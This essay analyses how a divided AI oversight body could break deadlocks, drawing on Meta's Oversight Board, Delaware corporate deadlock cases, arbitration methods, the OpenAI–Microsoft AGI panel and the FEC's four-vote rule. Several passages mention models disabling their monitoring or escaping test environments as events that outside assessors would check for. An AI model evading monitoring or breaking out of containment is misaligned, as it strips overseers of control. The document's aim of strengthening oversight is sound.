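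A faction of eleven could therefore fill every vacancy with allies but could not remove its opponents. The term rules would also slow it down. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and those who have done their work are renewed automatically. If everyone stayed for nine years, about two seats a year would open up. However, the bylaws do not fix the number of seats, so a majority might add allies without waiting for a vacancy if the managers agreed to appoint them.

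The rules require balance between seven regions of the world and give the board six months to restore it after a gap. They don't require balance in political opinion. An AI company that wanted to keep both sceptics of AI risk and worried members on its board would find the regional rule hard to copy, because a candidate's claim to be a sceptic is harder to check than where they live.

### How far the company is bound

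Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, and it must respond to the board's wider recommendations but can reject them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by December 2025. According to the board, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the board's recommendations in whole or in part. That is a much better record than Axon's, but partial adoption can vary widely in extent, and the figure does not distinguish difficult changes from easy ones.

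*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that even the board's binding rulings have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that breaks its contract with an outside board may owe compensation, but the board cannot force it to comply. However, Meta funds its board in advance, for six years or more, through grants it cannot take back, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately stopping the money.

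Meta can also get around the Oversight Board's rulings without breaking any contract, because the board judges posts largely by Meta's own rules and Meta can change them. Along with its decision on the two posts, the board published a note criticising the content of Meta's recent rule changes and the way Meta had made them. An AI review board would have the same problem if it could block any model that failed the company's safety policy, but the company could rewrite that policy shortly before a review.

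### Advice to AI companies

Two members of the Oversight Board have recommended its design to AI developers. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for an oversight body with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, and published decisions with reasons. The body would make some binding decisions, and the company would have to answer its advice in public. It would also apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, as the Oversight Board applies international human rights law.

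A duty to answer in public would have been useful at Axon, because the company would have had to explain itself after the eight-to-four vote. The advice about standards is harder to follow, because no comparable body of law defines how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

In October, the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter demands that an oversight body have diverse members, not work in isolation, and be independent of the company it oversees. The board has an interest in the matter because it is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, as Bell (2026) reported in July in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

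Yoshino and Lemos focus mostly on protecting the overseers from the company, and their list of minimum requirements does not mention voting thresholds. Schuett and colleagues cover thresholds in more detail but do not recommend one, since they think the right design depends on the company. They warn that a high threshold or quorum could bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that meets only when the company asks could not respond to an emergency.

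One option they mention is quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel. Each member gets a budget of credits, and casting k votes on one motion costs k² credits. Suppose nine members have 100 credits each for 25 releases, and everyone spends four credits on each release, which buys two votes. Four cautious members then lose to the other five by eight votes to ten. If one release worries the four far more than the rest, they can spend 16 credits each on it and win by 16 to ten, though they will have fewer credits for later releases. But if they think every release is dangerous, they have to spread their credits evenly and will lose every time.

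Schuett and colleagues prefer binding decisions, which they think would reduce risk more, but they expect most companies to refuse. Their compromise is to let the company's directors override the outside board by the same majority. After an eight-to-four vote, for example, six of a company's nine directors would have to vote to proceed. Under this rule, Axon's directors might well have overridden the outside board, but they would have had to consider its objections before the company announced anything, and each would have had to take a position on arming drones in schools.

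## Evenly split companies: courts, tie-breakers, buyouts and arbitrators

When two founders who each own half a company fall out, neither can win a vote because there is no swing member. Neither can gain control by waiting for the other's allies to resign, either. Company lawyers have dealt with such deadlocks for generations by bringing in a tie-breaker, separating the owners or sending the dispute to an arbitrator. An AI oversight body could copy only some of these methods.

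### TransPerfect

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), Elting held 50 of the company's 100 shares, Shawe held 49 and his mother held one, which let the company claim the benefits of majority ownership by women. His mother could have broken ties, but she had given her son a proxy over her share, so each founder controlled half the shareholder votes. Although the bylaws provided for three directors unless the shareholders chose another number, Elting and Shawe had been the only two since 2007, so the board could also split evenly.

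Each founder used the deadlock to extract concessions by holding up the other's acquisitions, hiring, bonuses and office locations, which the trial court called "mutual hostaging". Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending a patent case, while Shawe refused to sign leases and interfered with the payroll. The company was still profitable, but it had made no acquisitions since 2013, although they had generally brought in 16.5–20% of annual revenue. Factions on an AI oversight body could do the same if both had a veto, for example by blocking the testing budget until the other side gave way on a release.

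In May 2014 Elting asked Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to appoint a custodian and have the company sold. Section 226 of the state's company law allows the court to appoint a custodian if the shareholders are too divided to elect new directors. The court can also appoint one if the directors are too divided to act, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. A custodian must keep the business going unless the court orders otherwise.

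After a six-day trial, the court appointed a custodian to mediate. When that failed, it considered three options:

| Option | The court's view |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | the dysfunction would go on harming the business |
| Appoint a custodian as third director or tie-breaker | an outsider, and so the court, might have to supervise the company for decades |
| Appoint a custodian to sell the company | a last resort, but the only way to separate the founders |

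The court chose the sale on 13 August 2015 and issued the detailed order in July 2016. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order four to one on 13 February 2017. The dissenting judge, Karen Valihura, argued that shares are personal property, so a court should not force owners to sell them unless a statute expressly allows it. She pointed out that nobody had cited an earlier section 226 case in which a court ordered a sale over an owner's objection. The majority answered that people who buy shares in a Delaware company know the court has broad powers over deadlocks.

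Shawe fought the sale order with what the Delaware Court of Chancery called "an aggressive campaign of collateral litigation", then won the auction. TransPerfect gives the price as $770 million, which would make Elting's half worth about $385 million before costs. The court approved the sale on 15 February 2018, and the Supreme Court affirmed it on 3 May, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*. The process took almost four years and gave full control to Shawe, who the court found had falsified company records and secretly read Elting's emails.

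The court's reason for rejecting a tie-breaker applies much less to an oversight body. Elting and Shawe were fairly young and could have run the company together for decades, whereas a commissioner or trustee usually serves a fixed term. A tie-breaker could serve only until the next member is replaced.

### Coster v. UIP: ending a tie by adding an owner

The owners of UIP, a real estate services company, were also split evenly, but its directors ended the tie themselves. According to Midpage's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, Steven Schwat owned half the shares, and Marion Coster inherited the other half from her husband, one of the founders. In 2018 the two deadlocked at shareholder meetings, and Coster asked the court to appoint a custodian under section 226. While her case was pending, the board issued new shares to Peter Bonnell, a director and long-time employee, for $41,289.67. Each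 of the three now held a third, so Coster could no longer block anything the two men agreed on, and there was no longer a tie for a custodian to break.

The board could do this because, by default, directors stay in office when shareholders cannot elect new ones, and UIP's directors were Schwat and two allies. The tie between the shareholders therefore kept Schwat's side in control of the board, which then ended the tie in his favor. This resembled capture, because it quickly changed who controlled the company and Coster could not reverse it by voting.

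The Delaware Court of Chancery first upheld the share sale because the price and the way the board set it were fair. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court sent the case back because, as Midpage explains, a fair price did not settle whether the directors had acted for a proper purpose. The Court of Chancery upheld the sale again in May 2022. Taft's *Delaware Chancery Approves Deadlocked Board's Stock Issuance* (2022) concludes from that ruling that a board may, "in certain circumstances", act in good faith when it deliberately dilutes a 50% owner to break a deadlock. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling on 28 June 2023.

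The law review article *Coster v. UIP* (2024) describes the final decision as an attempt to reconcile several older standards. One came from a 1988 case in which Blasius Industries, a shareholder in Atlas Corporation, wanted to enlarge Atlas's board from seven members to fifteen and elect eight new directors. Atlas's directors promptly added two seats and filled them. Because the charter capped the board at fifteen, Blasius could win at most six seats against the incumbents' nine. The court accepted that the directors had acted in good faith but still undid the appointments, because the directors had no compelling justification for frustrating a shareholder vote.

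Since 2023, a Delaware court asks two questions when a board interferes with an election or with voting rights in a contest for control. CCH's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review* sets them out:

1. Did the board face a real threat to an important interest of the company, and were its motives proper rather than selfish or disloyal?
2. Was its response reasonable in relation to that threat? The response must go no further than necessary, and it must not take away the shareholders' vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

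The courts upheld the UIP board's sale of shares to Bonnell. They accepted that the directors wanted to reward and keep him, and that appointing a custodian with sweeping powers might have allowed business partners to cancel important contracts. They also reasoned that Coster could still form a majority by allying with Bonnell. That seems generous to the board, since Bonnell was already Schwat's ally. The directors could have offered the shares to someone both owners trusted.

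In the earlier example, five of nine members hold a release, then create four new seats for their allies. The threat may be real and the five may be sincere, but holding the release deals with the threat. The new seats would remain after engineers had fixed the model, so they go further than necessary and should fail the test's second question.

The test is harder to apply if the faction says the other members will release the next model and kill everyone. Almost any response looks reasonable if the threat is human extinction, so the judge would have to decide how likely extinction is, which is what the members disagree about. A charter that copied the test could avoid this by banning some responses regardless of the threat, such as adding seats without notice. It would also need to specify who applies the test and how quickly, because Coster waited about five years for a final answer.

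### Tie-breakers agreed in advance

Owners can avoid years in court by agreeing on a procedure while they still get along. A typical joint venture contract might run like this:

1. One side gives written notice that the board has tied on the same question twice.
2. The question goes to more senior people, such as the chief executives of the two parent companies, who have 30 days to settle it. Lawyers call this escalation.
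3. A mediator helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose an answer.
4. A neutral director or an arbitrator decides.
5. If the matter is too fundamental for an outsider to decide, either side can start a buyout.

The neutral director may sit on the board permanently or vote only on ties. A permanent director hears every discussion but effectively runs the company whenever the owners disagree. One who votes only on ties has less power but may know little about the business. Anthropic's chief executive can break ties on its board, but he is not neutral when the vote is on his own proposals.

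If the owners never agreed on a neutral director, some courts can appoint a provisional one. Delaware allows this for close corporations, which have few shareholders, and California allows it for boards split evenly between two sides. Under Delaware's rule, the provisional director must be impartial and cannot be a shareholder or creditor. They have one vote, like any other director, and serve until the court or a majority of the shareholders removes them. A provisional director intrudes less on the company than a custodian with broad powers. An AI company could write a similar office into its charter.

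Escalation works when the people higher up care about more than the dispute. Two parent companies that do other business together may not want to ruin that relationship over a disagreement about one factory. The factions on an AI oversight body usually have no such superiors, although a government commission could refer a question to a minister or the legislature.

The procedure also needs a rule for the period before the body decides. If a model goes on sale unless the body objects, customers will have it long before the 30 days are up. A temporary hold would prevent that, but it gives the cautious faction a reason to use all 30 days. A fixed end date limits how much they can gain by delaying.

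### Buy-sell clauses

A buy-sell clause, also called a shotgun clause or a Texas shootout, lets one owner name a price for half the company and makes the other choose whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose both owners know that each half is worth $50 million. If the first owner names $40 million, she will have to sell her half for $10 million less than it is worth, and if she names $60 million, she will have to overpay for the other half by $10 million. She therefore does best to name $50 million.

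Yet owners rarely use these clauses. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier, 2010) suggests that this is because one owner often knows more than the other about what the company is worth. Suppose each half is equally likely to be worth $40 million or $60 million, and only one owner knows which. If the uninformed owner names $50 million, her partner buys her half if it is worth $60 million and sells her the other half if it is worth $40 million, so she loses $10 million either way.

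The informed owner has little reason to start the procedure either. If he understates the value, his partner may buy at the low price, so he cannot use the clause to profit from what he knows. He would rather make an ordinary offer to buy, which she can refuse but cannot use to buy his share at the same price. In the model, both owners therefore avoid buy-sell offers, and some negotiations fail even though a single owner would run the company better. Laboratory experiments by Brooks, Landeo and Spier supported these predictions. Landeo and Spier later proposed that judges order a buy-sell procedure in deadlocked companies and make the better-informed owner name the price.

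The clause also favors the richer owner. If she knows that her partner cannot raise $30 million, she can name that price, and he will have to sell her his half, which is worth $50 million.

A public oversight body has no equivalent of a buyout. Its members hold their votes on behalf of other people, so they have no right to sell those votes, and a sale would show only which faction had more money. More importantly, a buyout works because the seller can stop caring what happens to the company, as Elting could once she had been paid for her share of TransPerfect. If the sceptics paid a cautious member to leave an AI oversight body, she would still be exposed to any catastrophe that followed. So would everyone else, and they would have lost the member most likely to object.

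One side of a dispute inside an AI company can leave, but this may not reduce the danger they were arguing about. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 after disagreements about its direction. They founded Anthropic, and both companies then worked on building the technology.

### Two kinds of arbitration

An arbitrator settles a dispute without taking over either side's seat. In conventional arbitration, she can impose any outcome she thinks right. In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for players' salaries, each side submits a proposal and she must choose one of the two.

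Suppose the sceptical and cautious factions cannot agree on how many months a model must be tested before release, and the arbitrator privately thinks six months is right. A conventional arbitrator might award six months, or the midpoint between the two factions' proposals. A final-offer arbitrator picks whichever proposal is closer to six months.

| Sceptics propose | Cautious members propose | Award if she splits the difference | Final-offer award |
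|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 9 months | 5.5 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 9 months | 6.5 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |

If the arbitrator splits the difference, the cautious faction loses a month and a half by lowering its demand from twelve months to nine. Under final-offer arbitration, the same concession wins it the case, unless the sceptics respond by moving their offer to four months. Each side therefore has a reason to be more moderate than the other, which was the original argument for the method.

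The two sides don't converge completely, because they don't know exactly what the arbitrator thinks. Under a theory the economist Henry Farber worked out in 1980, if both sides expect her view to follow a bell curve and care only about the average result, their offers will end up about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the average is six months and the standard deviation is two, the offers are about 3.5 and 8.5 months. If the standard deviation is four, they are about one and eleven months, so an unpredictable arbitrator has to impose one of two extreme proposals.

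*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel, 1992) tested whether final-offer arbitration makes people more likely to settle on their own. Pairs of volunteers bargained over money under different rules. The arbitrators' idea of a fair award came from the same distribution in each system, so the systems could be compared directly. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and a pair that failed to agree lost everything. They were also rarer under conventional arbitration when the award was harder to predict, probably because people dislike risk.

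These results suggest that arbitration should not be too easy to use, because members have less reason to settle if a tie does them no harm. On an AI oversight body, however, a tie may harm only the faction that dislikes the default outcome. The experiments also involved small sums of money, which people can divide. A member who thinks a release could kill her children may refuse to settle however expensive the dispute becomes.

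Final-offer arbitration has no advantage when the question is whether to release a model. One side proposes yes, the other proposes no, and neither can moderate its position, so the arbitrator casts the deciding vote under either system. The method is more useful for questions of degree, such as the length of testing, the number of early users or the size of a safety budget.

### Who could be neutral about AI risk?

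Labour arbitrators stay neutral partly because they want more work. Unions and employers both have to accept them, so an arbitrator who always sides with employers will soon have no cases. An AI oversight body might need an arbitrator only once a year, which is too rare for this incentive to have much effect.

Another common method is for the two sides to take turns striking names from a list until one is left. This leaves the candidate in the middle of the list, so whoever writes the list has most of the power over the outcome. Suppose seven candidates put the chance of catastrophe from a model at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The cautious faction strikes the three lowest and the sceptics strike the three highest, which leaves the candidate at 1%. Her estimate is above the 0.5% break-even point from the earlier example, so she orders a hold. If the list had a candidate at 0.05%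 instead of the one at 30%, the same procedure would leave the candidate at 0.3%, who would allow the release.

The need for technical knowledge makes the search harder, since people who know enough to judge a frontier model have usually formed a view on AI risk or worked for a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations that would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Sceptical members could object that several of these organisations exist because their founders worry about AI, while cautious members could object that OpenAI controls what the assessors see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

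Both factions might still accept evidence from these organisations, even if they would not let them decide the dispute. Assessors can report whether a model disabled its monitoring, and the sceptics can check the logs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before OpenAI's announcement, recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear procedures for escalating concerns. A divided body could use such reports as shared evidence and still make the decision itself.

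An arbitrator can settle whether a model broke out of its test environment, much as a court settles who caused a car crash, but she cannot settle whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is worth taking, because the factions could accept all her findings and still disagree. Her answer to a seemingly factual question, such as whether the risk is above 1%, would be one more opinion, because nobody can check it. This is a reason for both sides to agree on a trigger, such as a specified result on a specified test, before they know which model will set it off. The arbitrator then only has to confirm that it happened. International trade panels similarly judge governments' conduct against rules that those governments have already accepted.

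### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which lasted six months. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces its origins to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. This made the arrival of AGI a contractual event worth billions of dollars, but the companies had no agreed way to recognise it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly replaced this with a financial test, which would be met once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could apply that test, but it measures the ability to generate profit, which is quite different from the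 ability to outperform humans at most work.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, however capable the models became.

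The panel no longer exists. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the panel, but Hayden Field's (2026) *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* reported that "there's no independent panel" any more. There is no public record of the panel deciding a case. The companies apparently reopened the deal for reasons that had little to do with AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract.

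A suitable case arrived about four months later, on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. A panel would have had trouble verifying such a claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, although researchers have proposed many.

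An oversight body should not be able to cancel an arrangement that protects the public the way two companies can cancel one that exists for their own benefit. If a simple majority can abolish the arbitrator, the faction that expects to lose the next case will try to do so. The charter could require as many votes to abolish the arbitrator as to amend the charter, and could let any case already under way finish.

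Even a numerical trigger needs careful drafting, because a score can depend on the testing software. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar games, with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a charter required a hold at 80%, the cautious faction would cite the higher score and the sceptics the lower one, and both scores would be correct. The members would have to specify the software along with the score, preferably before either faction knew which version would help it.

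## The US Federal Election Commission: four votes needed out of six

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal election campaigns. The US Congress deliberately designed it so that it can split evenly. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three of them, and most important decisions need four votes.

Four out of six is only a simple majority, the same one by which OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023. At the FEC it forces the parties to cooperate, because neither can hold four seats. Neither party has taken control, but the commission has often been unable to act.

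### Why both parties have to agree

Congress created the commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. A party that controlled such a regulator could investigate its opponents just before an election and ignore complaints about its own candidates. In November 2026, ten former Republican commissioners wrote in a letter that the commission's design "prevents either political party from exercising biased control" over enforcement (quoted in Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

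The president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Decisions that need four votes include writing rules, opening investigations, going to court and issuing advisory opinions, which are official answers to people who ask whether a plan is legal (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). The requirement stays at four however many seats are empty, so a decision fails if three members of a full commission refuse to support it, or if one refuses when only four are in office.

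An enforcement case has to get four votes several times. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, described the process in a report she published in the month she resigned, Ravel (2017), in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*:

1. Someone files a sworn complaint, and the accused can reply.
2. The commission's nonpartisan lawyers recommend what to do.
3. Four commissioners must find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law before staff can investigate.
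4. Four must then find probable cause.
5. Four must approve a settlement or, if talks fail, a lawsuit.

The third step matters most for a divided body. A finding of "reason to believe" means only that the question deserves investigation, not that anyone broke the law. Three members who doubt the complaint can therefore prevent the commission from collecting evidence that might change their minds.

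### How often the commission deadlocks

The commissioners split on 0.9% of 1,036 enforcement votes in 2003 and 34.2% of 386 in 2019, according to Holman and Winchester's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, an analysis for the campaign group Public Citizen. The share was below 2% every year until 2007 and has been at least 10% every year since. The four-vote requirement did not change, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. Ravel blamed three Republican commissioners who, in her view, opposed the law they were supposed to enforce.

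She also found that none of the cases closed in 2006 were closed because of deadlock, compared with 12.5% of those closed in 2016. Penalties in enforcement cases fell from more than $5.5 million to $595,425 over the same period. Court rulings made more kinds of spending legal during those years, so deadlock may not explain the whole drop.

The share of deadlocked cases depends heavily on what one counts. Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*, gave Congress figures for cases the commission had considered since April 2019 and closed by May 2023:

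| What counts as a deadlocked case | Cases discussed in closed meetings | With cases settled by a single written vote added |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote in which no position got four votes | 64% | 46.7% |
| Every vote split, except the vote to close the file | 14% | 10.3% |

The three commissioners argued that the 64% figure is misleading. They said members often propose motions they expect to lose, to put their preferred outcome on record, and then agree on something else. They added that cases reach a meeting only if someone disagrees at first, so leaving out the 168 cases that never reached one makes the commission look more divided than it is.

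Conversely, Ravel objected that an earlier Republican count, which found bipartisan agreement in 86% of votes in 2016, included votes to approve minutes, promote staff and issue standard fines for late paperwork.

The case for the commission is strongest for its routine work. Its vice chairman said in *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey* (Cooksey, 2023) that members had reached bipartisan agreement in 90% of more than 500 enforcement cases closed since January 2021, and that they had answered 41 of 45 requests for advisory opinions.

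Both accounts can be true. A commission that agrees on nine cases in ten may still fail at its main job if the tenth is usually the most serious. In an early study, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that only about 13% of enforcement cases deadlocked, but that those cases involved major policy questions and always split the members along party lines. Some of the agreements may also be weak. Ravel wrote that members who wanted a full investigation sometimes accepted a narrow one because the alternative was nothing.

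### A tie closes the case

If fewer than four members vote to proceed, the FEC's policy is to dismiss the complaint. The person who filed it can sue, but the judge needs to know why the commission dismissed it, and a tied commission has no agreed reason. The courts therefore review the reasons of the members who voted no and treat them as controlling, according to an opinion from the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2019).

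The three members who block a case thus decide its outcome and provide the official explanation. If they cite "prosecutorial discretion", the freedom to choose which cases to pursue, courts usually will not review the decision.

A political group called End Citizens United challenged this arrangement after the commission dismissed two of its complaints. A three-judge panel ruled against the group in an opinion by Rao (2024). The group asked for a rehearing, arguing that Congress had let courts review dismissals because it expected deadlocks (End Citizens United PAC, 2024). The full court heard the case, and several judges seemed to doubt the precedent. One worried that commissioners "could always inject prosecutorial discretion" into a decision, according to a press report republished by End Citizens United.

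Ravel describes a case to show how a tie can change policy. A group called the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity spent $4.77 million on political advertisements in 2010, 85% of its spending that year. The FEC's lawyers thought it should have registered as a political committee, which would have meant disclosing how it raised its money. After a limited investigation, three commissioners refused to find a violation, and the case ended with no penalty.

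Those three members could not have repealed the registration rule, because that takes four votes. But other groups could see that the commission would not enforce it. The three members who favor strict enforcement have no equivalent power, because three votes are not enough to impose a penalty. Since the default is no enforcement, members who oppose enforcement can loosen the law without a majority, while those who support it need a majority to keep the law as it is.

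One Republican commissioner, Lee Goodman, accepted much of this description and defended the result. Ravel quotes him as saying, "Congress set this place up to gridlock." The best argument for his position is that campaign finance law restricts political speech, so wrongly punishing a candidate may be worse than letting a guilty one go. That justifies requiring broad support for a penalty. It is a weaker reason to require the same support for an investigation, although an investigation can also hurt a campaign.

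A tie also leaves campaigns unsure what the law is. Garrett notes that some lawyers take a deadlock as permission to test the limits of the law, because the commission found no violation, while others think it leaves the question open. Cautious campaigns may therefore avoid conduct that bolder ones engage in.

### When too few members remain

With fewer than four members, the commission cannot take any of these decisions even if everyone in office agrees. It had too few members for six months in 2008, for about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and, later in 2020, for about six more months. The fourth lapse, which began in 2025, is the longest.

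Four departures caused it or made it worse:

| Date in 2025 | Commissioner | How the seat became empty | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Sean Cooksey (Republican) | resigned to work for the vice president | 5 |
| 31 January | Ellen Weintraub (Democrat) | dismissed by President Trump, which she disputed | 4 |
| 30 April | Allen Dickerson (Republican) | resigned at the end of his term | 3 |
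| 3 October | Trey Trainor (Republican) | resigned and ran for Congress | 2 |

Only two Democrats remained, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. Broussard's term had expired in 2023, but commissioners may stay until a successor takes office. That rule can keep seats filled when the president is slow to nominate someone, but members are still free to leave.

The two Democrats do not control the commission. A depleted commission can do almost nothing except approve basic administrative matters by majority vote, under internal rules that require the majority to include members of more than one party.

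The backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, and about a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The FEC has recovered from a backlog before. After regaining full membership in December 2020, it cut the number of enforcement reports waiting for commissioners from 223 to 19 by August 2023, according to Cooksey. But the longer a lapse lasts, the more cases expire before anyone can vote on them.

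In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Presidents have usually nominated members of both parties together, and Senator Alex Padilla complained in *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners* that Trump had ignored the candidate whom Democrats proposed. The nominations made little progress until after the midterm elections, when Republicans had only weeks left in control of the Senate. The Senate was due to vote on both nominees on the evening of 7 December, and Greenwood (2026) considered confirmation likely in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*.

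With two more members, the commission would have four, so every decision would have to be unanimous. Broussard told NOTUS that there would be "additional work from the commissioners to get to four votes".

Empty seats made action easier at OpenAI, where three departures in 2023 lowered the number of votes needed to remove the chief executive from five to four. The FEC needs four votes however many seats are filled, so anyone who prefers inaction has a reason to keep seats empty. The president can do this by not nominating anyone, the Senate by not voting on nominees, and members by resigning.

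### Whether a party label guarantees a different opinion

Many American commissions have party-balance requirements, which usually limit each party to a bare majority of the seats. A president might get around this limit by choosing members of the other party who agree with him. For example, a Democratic president could fill the Republican seats with liberal Republicans.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, found that this has become less of a problem. As party membership and ideology have become more closely linked, a president's appointees from the other party have become more likely to share that party's views than the president's. The requirements therefore now produce commissions with a wider range of opinion.

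That finding concerns the appointees' ideology, so it is indirect evidence about how they vote. Ravel cites more direct evidence from the FEC, an NBC News analysis of votes on whether to investigate in cases closed since 2015. The Republicans voted together 98% of the time and the other three members 87% of the time. Party is therefore a good predictor of votes at the FEC, as the design requires, but this also means that a commissioner rarely votes with the other side to break a tie.

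### Trump v. Slaughter

A balanced commission is less secure if the president can dismiss the members who disagree with him. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Federal law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. In the Court's view, the FTC exercises that power by making binding regulations, judging cases and suing in the government's name.

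The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now look doubtful. In a separate case the same day, the court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, and one that could fine companies or block models would almost certainly exercise executive power.

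The effect of dismissals depends on the voting rule. The FTC typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other. If the president fires those two and the remaining three can decide by majority, his party has full control. Justice Elena Kagan warned in 2025 that the power to dismiss members could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

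If a president fires all three opposition members of a six-member commission that needs four votes, the three members from his own party cannot decide anything, and the limit of three members per party prevents him from adding a fourth. He can therefore shut the commission down, although the four-vote rule still stops him from using it against his opponents. Even if he fires no one, members who know that he can fire them may avoid votes that would anger him.

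The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, although either could make a commission slower or unable to act. These requirements would make it less useful to fire dissenting members but would not protect their jobs.

### An AI commission with three cautious members and three sceptics

Congress could create a six-member AI commission with three sceptics of AI risk and three more cautious members, and require four votes for any decision. If companies could release models unless the commission objected, the sceptics would be in the position of the FEC's Republicans. They could block every investigation and effectively set the safety standard by making clear what they would refuse to punish. If each model needed a licence, the cautious members could set the standard instead, because they could block any licence they thought unsafe.

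A party limit would not create this balance on AI. It works at the FEC because Republicans and Democrats disagree about campaign finance, but both parties include people who worry about AI and people who dismiss the worry. A president could comply with the limit by choosing three Republicans and three Democrats who all agree with him about AI. Feinstein and Hemel found that this kind of evasion had become harder on other issues.

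Congress could ask outside groups on each side to suggest candidates, but the 2026 FEC nominations show how easily a president can ignore such a custom. Congressional leaders could not appoint the members themselves. They chose four of the FEC's original six, but the Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1976.

The FEC's most avoidable mistake is requiring as many votes to investigate as to punish. An AI commission could let three members order a test or demand a company's records, but require four to impose a fine or stop a release. The sceptics could then no longer stop the commission from finding out whether a model had escaped its test environment. Three hostile members might use this power to harass a company, so the law could limit each investigation to 60 days unless a fourth member agreed to extend it.

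Congress would also have to decide what happens when seats are empty. The FEC can return to an old complaint if it regains its quorum in time, but an AI commission could not recall a model whose weights had spread while the commission lacked a quorum. Under a licensing system, no new model could be released during a lapse, so AI companies would press the president and the Senate to fill the seats quickly. But a president could also stop all new models by dismissing three commissioners, without persuading anyone that a particular model was dangerous.

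## Internet standards: rough consensus and how objections are settled

The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to open an investigation, whatever the members' reasons. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards behind email and much of the web, tries to decide by asking whether anyone in a working group has raised a problem that the group has not dealt with, rather than by counting votes. In principle, a good objection from five people can stop a proposal that a hundred support, and additional objectors make no difference unless they bring a new argument.

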